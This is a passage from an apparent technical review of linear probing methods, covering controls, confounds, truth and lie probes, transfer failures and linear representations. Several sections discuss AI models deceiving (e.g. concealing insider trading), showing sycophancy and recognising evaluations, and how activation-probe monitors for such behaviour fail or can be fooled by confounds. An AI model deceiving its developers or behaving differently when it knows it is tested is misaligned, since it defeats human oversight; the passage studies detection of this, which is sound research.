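The within-position control is more informative here than the origin control. A linear probe may fit an arbitrary label for each of 200 positions poorly, even if it could easily fit a success rate that declines along the chain. The origin control could therefore underestimate how much position helps with the real labels. The within-position control keeps the actual success rate at each position, and a probe that can use only those rates reaches about 0.55, so position explains little of the 0.836.

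For Qwen, the label was hardly recoverable on a task about causal judgements, although the averages don't show this. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.524, which is 0.042 above the within-position control and 0.021 below the origin control.

Each control probe used the penalty that worked best for the real labels. Tuning the penalty to the control labels might have raised their scores somewhat, but it seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 0.28. The controls also don't account for other features that differ between tokens at the same position, such as whether the token is a number.

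### Shuffled labels and random directions

The within-position control is a restricted form of an older test, in which the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the entire procedure, including fitting the probe, and records the score. These scores show how well the procedure can score when the labels have no real connection to the activations.

The entire procedure includes every choice the researcher makes along the way, such as which layer to report. In the earlier example, all 32 layers perform at chance, but picking the one with the highest accuracy on 100 test examples gives about 60%. If the researcher picks the best layer again after each shuffle, the shuffled scores will also be about 60%, so a score of 60% on the real labels won't stand out. If the researcher shuffles only at the layer already chosen, the shuffled scores will be about 50%, and the comparison won't reveal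 the bias from choosing the best layer.

Shuffling also has to preserve any structure that the probe could exploit. If a dataset contains near-copies of sentences and the researcher shuffles the labels one by one, the copies will usually get unrelated labels, so memorising them will no longer help the probe in the control. Shuffling labels between whole groups of copies avoids this.

Some studies instead use random directions as the control. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test questions from ordinary user requests. They wrote the direction as the average difference in activations between the two prompts in each of 16 pairs, one worded as if from a real user and the other as if from an evaluator. On new prompts, half from real conversations and half from a test of honesty, this direction reached an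 AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models. Random directions, scored on the same kind of test prompts, had an AUROC of around 0.5 at every layer.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the average AUROC over random directions is 0.5 for any two sets of prompts, however different they are. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4. Only the spread around 0.5 is informative, and with thousands of dimensions it is usually tiny. Suppose two classes of activations have 4,096 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are a distance of 4 apart. The best direction separates them with an AUROC of 0.998. Along a random direction, the gap between the means is typically only 4/√4,096, or about 0.06, which gives an AUROC between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

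So random directions show that not just any direction would find the separation, but they don't test what fitting can achieve, because they involve no fitting. A closer control for the probe of Heidari and colleagues would randomly swap the two labels within each of the 16 pairs, recompute the average difference and score that direction. This direction would come from the same 16 pairs as the real one. It might separate the test prompts better than a random direction does, since differences between real activations tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot.

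Random directions are more useful when a high score might come from picking the best of many layers. The same study examined whether the probe's score on a prompt predicts how strongly the model's written output shows awareness of being tested, as judged by another language model. The probe's highest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188 in absolute value, in Qwen3-32B. The best correlation from random directions in that model was 0.134, and in four of the six models the best correlation from random directions was higher than the probe's. The best random result was picked from the same layers, so it shows how much correlation the search alone can produce.

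### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture, input and activation size as the trained one, but its weights are random. If a probe does as well on the untrained network's activations as on the trained network's, the network's training isn't needed to explain the result.

Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network while its weights were still random. The probe's test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

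The location of the improvement makes sense. A layer that only takes weighted sums can't help a linear probe, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the inputs. A ReLU can help because it isn't linear. In the exclusive-or example, where no linear probe could beat guessing in cross-entropy, max(0, h₁ + h₂) and max(0, −h₁ − h₂) add up to 2 if the two entries are equal and to 0 if they differ, so a linear probe on these two numbers recovers the label perfectly. Even with random weights, a layer with many ReLU units will almost always make the four cases linearly separable.

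Random layers can therefore increase linear V-information, so probe error can fall with depth even if the network has learned nothing about the label. To tell how much of the fall in the ResNet-50 experiment is due to training, we would need to compare the trained network with the same network at initialisation. Random layers might help much less with photographs than with digits, which are already easy to classify from raw pixels, with 92% accuracy.

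For language models, the outcome depends on what exactly is random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, and ran an untrained recurrent network on top of them. Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's parameters. These are the accuracies of their linear probes:

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 |
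| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-2, random weights | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-2, trained | 89.6 | 48.8 |

Training the model seems to account for most of the probe's success on GPT-2 but to add less than a point on ELMo. The untrained ELMo layers still receive word vectors from a trained model, and these already contain much of the information needed for tagging. Li and colleagues also trained their probes for only one pass through the data, while Hewitt and Liang allowed about 40, so the low accuracy on random GPT-2 may be partly due to stopping the probes' training too early.

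A probe on ELMo's second layer gets 96.6% of the real part-of-speech tags right, hardly better than the 96.3% baseline. But the same kind of probe gets 10.5 points fewer of the random tags right than at baseline, because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe there relies less on recognising words and more on something the network has computed. The real-tag results alone might suggest that the layer has learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's inference is plausible, though control accuracy measures only indirectly what the probe on real tags relies on.

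Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that untrained recurrent layers were almost as good as trained ones for part-of-speech probing when the probes had plenty of training data. With less data, the trained layers were much better. An untrained network may therefore be a worse source for the label even if a probe on it eventually reaches the same accuracy.

### Simpler inputs

Since word identity explains so much of a probe's performance, one can train a second probe on word vectors that ignore context and subtract its performance from that of the activation probe. A positive difference means the label is more accessible from the activations than from the word alone.

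Whether BERT's activations do better than word vectors depends on which vectors one uses. In the part-of-speech experiment by Pimentel and colleagues, BERT's activations for Turkish did worse than fastText vectors but 0.52 bits better than vectors that started out random and were trained along with the probe. Both baselines represent the word without its context, but fastText had already learned from a large amount of text which words are used in similar ways, while the other vectors were trained only on the labelled examples. The result also depends on the label. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages, though the largest gain, in English, was 0.55 bits out of 4.48.

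Subtraction also misleads when the activation and the word contain different information about the tag. Suppose 90% of words have only one possible tag, and an activation identifies the tag of the ambiguous 10% but contains nothing about the others. A probe on the word alone gets the unambiguous 90% right and perhaps half of the rest, for an accuracy of 95%. A probe on the activation gets the ambiguous 10% right and perhaps a fifth of the rest by guessing, for 28%. The difference is −67 points, even though the activation identifies the tag of every word that is ambiguous on its own.

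Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline input to both probes. One probe sees the baseline B joined to the activation, and the other sees B joined to a vector of zeros of the same length. In the example, the probe with both inputs could reach 100%, and the activation gets credit for 5 points. Measured in cross-entropy, the difference estimates the *conditional V-information*:

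I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

By simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than its word vectors, which served as the baseline, and its second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that the part already available from the word vectors declines, while the rest remains accessible much deeper. For names and sentiment, conditioning hardly changed the pattern across layers.

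The true value from conditional probing can't be lower than the one from subtraction, because a linear probe given both inputs can set its weights on the baseline to zero. Yet for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional estimate was 0.17 bits and the subtracted one 0.18. This gap must come from estimation error, so differences of 0.01 bits in these results are not worth interpreting.

A high conditional score means that the label is recoverable from the activation and the baseline together, not necessarily from the activation alone. Suppose the activation is a single number, the label (0 or 1) plus a random number between −50 and 50, and the baseline is that same random number. On its own, the activation is nearly useless for predicting the label, and the baseline is completely useless. A probe given both can subtract the baseline from the activation and recover the label exactly,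 so the conditional V-information is 1 bit.

### Description length

The comparisons so far use a probe's final performance and ignore how many labels it took to train the probe to that level. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed a method that accounts for both. It measures how many bits someone would need to send all the labels to a receiver who already has the activations.

In their *online code*, the sender transmits the labels to a receiver in blocks. In the first block, a balanced binary label takes 1 bit because neither side has a trained probe yet. After each block, both sides train the same probe in the same way on all the labels sent so far, and use its probabilities to encode and decode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is its cross-entropy.

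Here is the calculation for 1,000 balanced binary labels:

| Labels | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 201–500 | first 200 | 0.4 | 120 |
| 501–1,000 | first 500 | 0.25 | 125 |

The description length is 405 bits, compared with 1,000 bits without the activations. The sender never transmits the probe's weights, because the receiver can reproduce them. The weights still add to the description length indirectly, because the probe predicts badly in the early blocks and the labels there take more bits to encode.

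A probe trained on a second set of activations might reach 0.25 bits per label after 100 examples, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.25 = 325 bits. The final cross-entropy alone would not show the 80-bit difference, because it is 0.25 bits in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how quickly the probe learns, which also separated trained from untrained layers in Zhang and Bowman's experiment.

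Memorising individual labels doesn't shorten the code, since the probe predicts each block before seeing its labels. If the labels were coin tosses, every block would take at least 1 bit per label on average, and more if the probe was overconfident. The random tags of a control task do take fewer bits once words start to recur. But a probe has to learn them word by word, so their code length should fall more slowly than that of the real tags. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this for parts of speech, where training on fewer sentences increased selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real tags.

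As Hewitt and colleagues note, the method doesn't remove the need to choose a probe family. The total code length also depends on the order of the labels, the size of the blocks, the penalty and the optimiser. If the first block in the example had 200 labels instead of 100 and nothing else changed, the code would be 40 bits longer. Description lengths for different activations are therefore comparable only if the labels, their order and the training procedure are the same.

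## Which property the probe has recovered

A low held-out loss can't confirm premise 4, that the recorded label measures the intended property. Training can lower the loss by using any feature of the activations that predicts the recorded label. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a feature that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other. If that feature isn't the intended property, it is a *confound*. Control labels don't reveal confounds either, because a probe that relies on one also does better on the real labels than on random ones.

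### A cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for tense. In the probing data, 95% of the past-tense sentences contain a time expression such as "yesterday", and only 5% of the present-tense ones do. A probe that detects only the time expression is right 95% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a second dataset where half the sentences of each tense contain such an expression, and to 5% on a third where the original proportions are reversed.

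Real probes are likely to use both the cue and the property. Suppose the activation also contains a noisy feature for tense itself, which is right in 90% of sentences and whose errors are independent of the cue's. The best weights are proportional to the log-odds, which are ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for the cue (right in 95% of sentences) and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the tense feature. Because the cue has the larger weight, it determines the probe's prediction whenever the two disagree.

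| Sentences where the cue agrees with the label | 95% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only: accuracy | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Cue only: AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Cue and tense: accuracy | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Cue and tense: AUROC | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Adding the tense feature lowers the cross-entropy on the probing data from 0.20 to 0.12 nats but doesn't change accuracy on any dataset. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 0.70 on new data even if it has found the property, because it gives more weight to something else. A probe using only the tense feature would be 90% accurate on all three datasets, but fitting would never produce it, because its loss on the probing data is higher.

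### Errors in the label

A label can also fail to measure the property when there is no confound. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of a balanced dataset, a probe that always gives the true tense is 90% accurate on the recorded labels, and its cross-entropy can't fall below 0.33 nats. With enough data, these errors don't change the best prediction, because the recorded label is still right more often than wrong for every kind of sentence.

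Systematic errors are worse. If a parser always tags "put" as present tense, the probe learns to do the same, and its mistakes count as correct because the test labels contain them too. About 85% of Conneau and colleagues' tense labels are correct, so a probe that always gave the true tense would score about 85%. Their probe scored 88.6%, so it may have reproduced some of the parser's mistakes. This evidence is weak because the 85% figure is uncertain by about five points.

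Labels from another language model raise the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings. They first labelled the responses with simple rules, such as whether an answer moved towards the user's stated opinion. But mentioning an opinion sometimes changes an answer at random in either direction, and the rule counted every change towards the user as sycophancy. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. The researchers still find even their best labels difficult to trust.

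Other labels record how a text came about instead of what it says. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, for example, consist of true but unfinished statements, such as one about Pluto's reclassification. Each appears twice, once after a system prompt that calls the assistant honest and once after one that calls it deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio fit the probe only to activations from the unfinished statement, whose words are identical in both versions. The probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive, but these activations also depend on the earlier text, so it might recover only that the word "deceptive" occurred in the prompt.

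### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes for truth have the longest record of disputes over what they recover. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small non-linear classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. A classifier that detected truth should classify "Paris is not in Australia" as accurately as "Paris is in France".

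Marks and Tegmark accepted the criticism, writing that such probes may be identifying "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". They responded by using simple, unambiguous statements, choosing activations that influence the model's output, and testing each probe on other topics and sentence structures. They found that linear probes did transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion more directly. It hypothesizes that whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. To test this, it trains probes on affirmative statements and evaluates them on negated statements about the same facts, using models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B.

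The property a probe recovers also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

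An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1. We would expect it from a probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together and ignores the "not". They match both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. This cue always agrees with the label in affirmative statements and never does in negated ones, as in the reversed dataset in the tense example. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but the presence of "not" can't be the whole cue, since no training sentence contained it.

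They also split the variation related to truth into two directions, following earlier research by Bürger and colleagues. True and false statements swap sides under negation along the first direction but not along the second. At layer 7, the first direction explained about 38% of the variation and the second about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, the second direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

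So some truth probes now work on negated statements, but other changes to the statements can still make a probe fail. One task used statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. At layer 25, a probe trained on the same task with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The correctness of the longer statements was therefore recoverable, but not by the probe trained on the shorter ones. Poulis and colleagues suspect that with two cities, the model can check each city without counting.

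Probes transferred better from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of factual statement, and 1.0 when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Arithmetic and geography share few surface cues, so this is good evidence for a more general property. But probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Longer statements in these data are also harder, so length may explain some of the failures.

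### True, believed and commonly asserted

Even a probe that passed all these tests might not have found truth. "Paris is in France" is true, the model will affirm it if asked, and the claim is common in text. In most truth datasets these three properties nearly always go together, so a probe for any one of them would score well. Other statements separate them, as in these examples for a model that knows the Moon story is a myth:

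| Statement | True | The model affirms it | Commonly asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | no | yes |
| An obscure fact that the model gets wrong | yes | no | no |

A researcher needs enough statements of the last kind to claim that a probe tracks truth, and enough of the last two kinds to claim that it tracks belief.

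Frequency alone can produce a linear "truth" direction, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences made of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In most sequences both attributes were the usual ones for their subjects, and in the rest both were random. A wrong first attribute therefore indicates that the second is random too, and a model that uses this information can predict the second attribute better. The models first memorised the usual pairs and then, more slowly, developed activations in which a linear classifier could separate true sequences from false ones.

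Nothing in this toy world distinguishes a true attribute from a frequent one. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore describe what probes find in real language models as a simple notion of truth, which is agreement with most of the training data. They also note that style and topic correlate with truth in natural text. Their experiment shows one way a truth direction could arise, but real models may still separate truth from frequency where training favors doing so.

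Belief is no easier to label. Hopkins and colleagues count a response as a lie only if it is false and contradicts what the model answered when asked neutrally. But they point out that a model playing a company spokesman may hold different beliefs in that role. The contradiction would then show a change of context instead of a lie, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to identify that change. A model's answer can also differ from what a probe recovers from its activations. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Kevin Liu and others that documented such cases and found that the probes were often better calibrated than the outputs when the model was uncertain.

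### Matched pairs

Researchers can rule out a confound by building pairs of examples that share it. If every prompt appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, a probe that recognises only the topic of the prompt classifies half of the examples correctly. Checkervarty (2026) uses such pairs in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, a study of probes that monitor conversations. Matched pairs can't show which of the differences between the two examples the probe relies on.

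A few extra examples can sometimes separate properties that still occur together. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, a professor states a belief and the assistant either agrees with it or corrects it. If the belief were always false, a probe could succeed by detecting agreement. So in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the assistant honestly agrees, and a probe that detects agreement gets these wrong.

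XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, applies the same idea to harmful requests. Its safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", contain the same alarming words as its unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes for unsafe prompts on four language models and tested each on types of prompt left out of training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they evidently detected more than alarming vocabulary.

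### Held-out categories

Holding out a whole category from training tests whether a probe's success on that category depends on cues found only there. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems with the earlier answers filled in. In the corrupted versions, one of these answers was wrong in one of five ways, such as being off by one, in the wrong unit or ten times too large. They trained a linear probe to detect corruption using four of the error types and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each type held out and for each of five model variants.

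The AUROC was above 0.91 in all 25 combinations. It was always 1.00 for wrong units and for answers ten times too large, and between 0.92 and 0.99 for answers off by one, which leave the fewest surface cues. A probe that had only memorised what each error type looks like would have failed this test. Goel and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a more abstract state of corruption.

The test pooled the clean problems across its five splits, so the probe apparently only had to tell new errors from clean examples it had already seen. A separate test that held out whole problems gave almost the same AUROC as ordinary cross-validation, so memorised problems are unlikely to explain the main result. But that test didn't also hold out an error type.

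The other gap is harder to dismiss. A probe trained on activations averaged over all tokens already reached about 0.91 at layer 0, where the activations are only the tokens' starting vectors, before the network has processed them. Much of the label must therefore be predictable from the words and digits alone. The paper attributes the result to earlier processing of the corruption, but no processing comes before layer 0. A text-only classifier trained on four error types and tested on the fifth would show how well these cues generalize to a new error type.

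The property is also narrower than "the model is about to fail". On corrupted problems, the same probe had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 when predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. Readers who saw only the detection score could easily have concluded that the probe predicts failure.

How well probes carry over between categories depends on the concept. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested them on the other kinds:

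| Label | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could harm someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Probes trained directly on the test distributions reached about 0.98 for all three labels, so linear probes could recover each of them. But a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing, by drifting off the subject or by contradicting a source, and a probe trained on one of these failures learned little about the others. (AI judges supplied the labels, and Checkervarty reports a hand check of 30% to 40% of the examples for the last two.)

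### Transfer to other people's data

Held-out categories from one dataset still share its author, format and labelling rules. Cues that depend on these fail on a transfer set that different people built in a different way. When Tsatsos moved his probes from XSTest to OR-Bench, another collection of safe and unsafe prompts, their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84. The text-only classifier fell to 0.64, so the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest.

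At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful. Tsatsos infers that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The OR-Bench labels came from automated moderation, so some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, though probably fewer than a third of the benign prompts are mislabelled.

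Probes for language proficiency fail more clearly. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and non-linear probes to predict language learners' proficiency levels from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.587 on new essays from the collections they were trained on, and 0.379 on essays from a collection held out of training. Their lead over a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

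An essay's level is confounded with its collection, so a probe can predict a good deal about the level by recognising the collection. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays are above the lower intermediate level, while only 1 of the 488 essays in one English collection is below it. The collections also differ in how they were labelled. In some, several people rated each essay, while in one the label records which course the student attended.

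The probes' score may have dropped partly because kappa tends to be lower when the true levels span a narrower range, and a single collection usually spans a narrower range than all nine together. The same effect may partly explain the baseline's drop from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' shrinking lead over the baseline is therefore better evidence of a confound than the drop in their own score.

Results for deception probes range from excellent to poor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on simple data and tested in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading. But the paper notes that the deception in these tests was generally obvious to anyone who read the whole transcript. The probes could therefore have responded to the content of the text, whether or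 not the model represented an intention to deceive.

They also criticise earlier studies for testing probes on *off-policy* text, meaning text the model under study didn't write. A probe trained on such text might learn how people write lies and miss how the model produces them. Hopkins and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning models to detect their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types from the training set, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, so the result may not carry over to linear probes, but it suggests that on-policy data alone don't solve the problem. Checkervarty reports that Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that how training data are generated matters most for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form.

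### A shifted threshold or a lost direction

When a probe fails on new data, its direction may still be right. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and means of −2 and +2, so that a threshold of 0 gives 97.7% accuracy. If a change of format lowers every score by 3, the means become −5 and −1. At the same threshold, the probe now detects only 16% of the positive examples, and its accuracy on balanced data drops to 58%. But its AUROC is still 0.998, and moving the threshold to −3 restores the original accuracy.

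Accuracy on a transfer set can't distinguish a shifted threshold from the loss of the direction, so researchers should also report AUROC. If AUROC stays high, a small labelled sample from the new data is enough to reset the threshold. If it falls, they can fit a new probe on the new data. A new probe that succeeds, as with the five-city lists, shows that the label is recoverable there in a different way. If the new probe also fails, the label may not be linearly recoverable from those activations.

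Both problems occurred in the OR-Bench test. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which tend to get lower scores. The probes had been fitted to all the XSTest prompts, so inflated scores on training examples may have pushed the threshold up. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell.

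### Monitoring and claims about knowledge

A probe used as a monitor needs to predict reliably where it is deployed, and a confound does no harm if it holds there too. If nearly all requests that sound harmful on a service are harmful, a probe that detects alarming language will work well enough. The same probe can be a poor monitor on a service with a different mix of requests. If there are ten benign requests that sound harmful for every harmful one, a probe that flags 35% of those benign requests and catches 70% of the harmful ones raises five false alarms for every correct one.

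A monitor therefore needs to be tested on a sample of real traffic, with a threshold chosen for that traffic, and tested again when the traffic changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly set their threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat raises a false alarm, and the probe then catches 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still consider this insufficient as a robust defence.

To support a claim about what a model knows, such as that it knew its answer was false, one needs a probe that still works when the model's belief does not correlate with truth, frequency, tone or role. Accuracy on ordinary traffic is little evidence that a probe does this, because such cases are rare there. The same is true of a monitor meant for situations nobody can sample in advance, such as a model's first serious attempt to deceive its developers. Its users cannot test it on data from those situations,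 so they have to rely on a claim about which property the probe recovers.

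## Whether a successful linear probe shows a linear representation

If a linear probe for tense has a low loss on new sentences and avoids every known confound, it still shows only that one weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts tense. Researchers who say that the model *represents tense linearly* often mean that tense is one of the properties that organise its activations. That is a claim about how the activations are arranged, and the probe does not measure most of that arrangement.

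Lee and colleagues found 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, with several meanings. One of these, from work by Park and colleagues, requires only that a linear probe can measure the concept, so a successful probe satisfies it by definition. Elhage and colleagues popularised a different one in 2022, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as an equation:

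h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

In a *linear representation*, the activation vector h is a sum of fixed vectors a, each multiplied by the value z of a feature, such as whether the text is a question. A linear probe tests for a different property, *linear accessibility*, which means that a weighted sum of the entries of h gives the value of a feature to within a small error.

### Reading a property from random features

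Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed on almost any sufficiently rich set of activations, including random ones. A *random feature* is a number computed from the input with untrained weights, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of an image's pixels. A linear probe can predict a ball's position from many such features, even though none of them relates specifically to balls.

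The reason is an averaging argument. Many smooth properties z can be written as an average over all possible random features ψ, each multiplied by a suitable weight β:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

Here x is the input and ω stands for the random weights inside a feature. If we draw d random features independently and give the i-th one the probe weight β(ω_i)/d, the probe's output for any given image is an average of d independent terms, each with expected value z(x), so it approaches z(x) as d grows. If no feature exceeds K in absolute value and the squared weights β² average at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. With K = 1 and R² = 50, the bound is 0.05 for 1,000 random features and 0.005 for 10,000.

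This success carries over to new inputs, unlike a perfect fit to coin-toss labels, so the property is recoverable. Smoothness matters because a property that changes abruptly with the input needs larger weights β, and therefore more features.

The theorem leaves open whether real networks are wide enough for this to happen. The low part-of-speech accuracy on the randomly reset GPT-2 suggests that random features don't make every label recoverable at ordinary widths. But the argument shows that a probe can succeed even when the activations aren't organised by the property at all.

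### The linear world model

For the stronger claim, Kutluozen and colleagues define a *linear world model*. Let z be a list of properties, rescaled so that they have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. A network has a linear world model of z if

h = Az + μ + ε

where A is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant vector, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with z and small. "Small" means that the average squared length of ε is at most σ² times the variance that Az contributes. With σ² = 0.01, the properties account for at least 99% of the variance of the activations.

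This standard is deliberately strong. A language model that can discuss cooking and chemistry must have activations that vary with much more than tense, so it can't meet the standard for tense alone. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose networks to meet it. They treat it as one end of a scale, with a rich set of random features at the other, and propose three measures of where a network lies between them.

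*Reverse predictivity* uses a linear regression to predict the whole activation from the properties. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that this regression explains. For example, an activation might have 100 uncorrelated entries, each with variance 1, where the first equals the property and the other 99 are unrelated to it. The forward R² is 1 because a probe can read the property off the first entry, but the reverse R² is 0.01. Multiplying the first entry by 100 leaves the forward R² at 1 and raises the reverse R² to 0.99.

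A single property can account for only one direction, so its reverse R² has a ceiling, which is the share of variance along the most variable direction. This direction is the first *principal component*. The second is the most variable direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. For r independent properties, the ceiling is the share of variance in the first r components. In the example before rescaling, no direction has more than 1% of the variance, so one property can have a reverse R² of at most 0.01. The researchers therefore report the reverse R² on its own and as a fraction of its ceiling.

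*Spectral concentration* measures how well the properties account for the most variable directions. It takes the first r principal components, rescales each to variance 1, and averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains.

The third measure is transfer. If the network encodes the property in the same directions under two conditions, such as two styles of drawing, a probe trained under one should work under the other.

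Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but high scores don't establish one.

### A simulation with known properties

To test the measures, Kutluozen and colleagues drew random points in a square and turned the two coordinates of each point into 256 cosines with random weights. A small ReLU network received the cosines and computed activations from them. One version had random weights, and the others were trained, together with a linear readout, to report the coordinates. These are the results for activations with 1,024 entries:

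| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

A linear probe can't distinguish the three networks, and the random network already had a forward R² close to 1 at a width of about 100.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, causes the difference between the two trained networks. The readout needs large weights to read a coordinate from a direction in which the activations vary little. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training moves the coordinates into the directions with the most variance. In the network trained with weight decay, two directions carried 99.57% of the variance.

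The theory predicts that the reverse R² of a random network falls towards 0 as unrelated variation accumulates, but the measured value levelled off near 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that the remainder in a real ReLU network doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. The inputs may also contribute, since a linear function of the coordinates already explains about a quarter of the variance of the 256 cosines. Spectral concentration separated the networks less well at this width, with values close to 1 for the trained networks and 0.71 for the random one.

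### An image network on rendered scenes

DINOv3 is an image network trained without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues ran it on 10,000 computer-drawn scenes in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the labels are the 12 numbers that specify their positions. They compared DINOv3 with an untrained copy of the network.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
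|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned ridge penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

(The correlations come from activations averaged over all patches of the image, and the other rows from a single summary vector with 768 entries.)

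A forward comparison can depend heavily on the penalty, as the second row shows. In this study, the untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained networks', so the same penalty restricted their probes far more. Tuning the penalty doubled the untrained copy's forward R² but hardly changed the trained network's.

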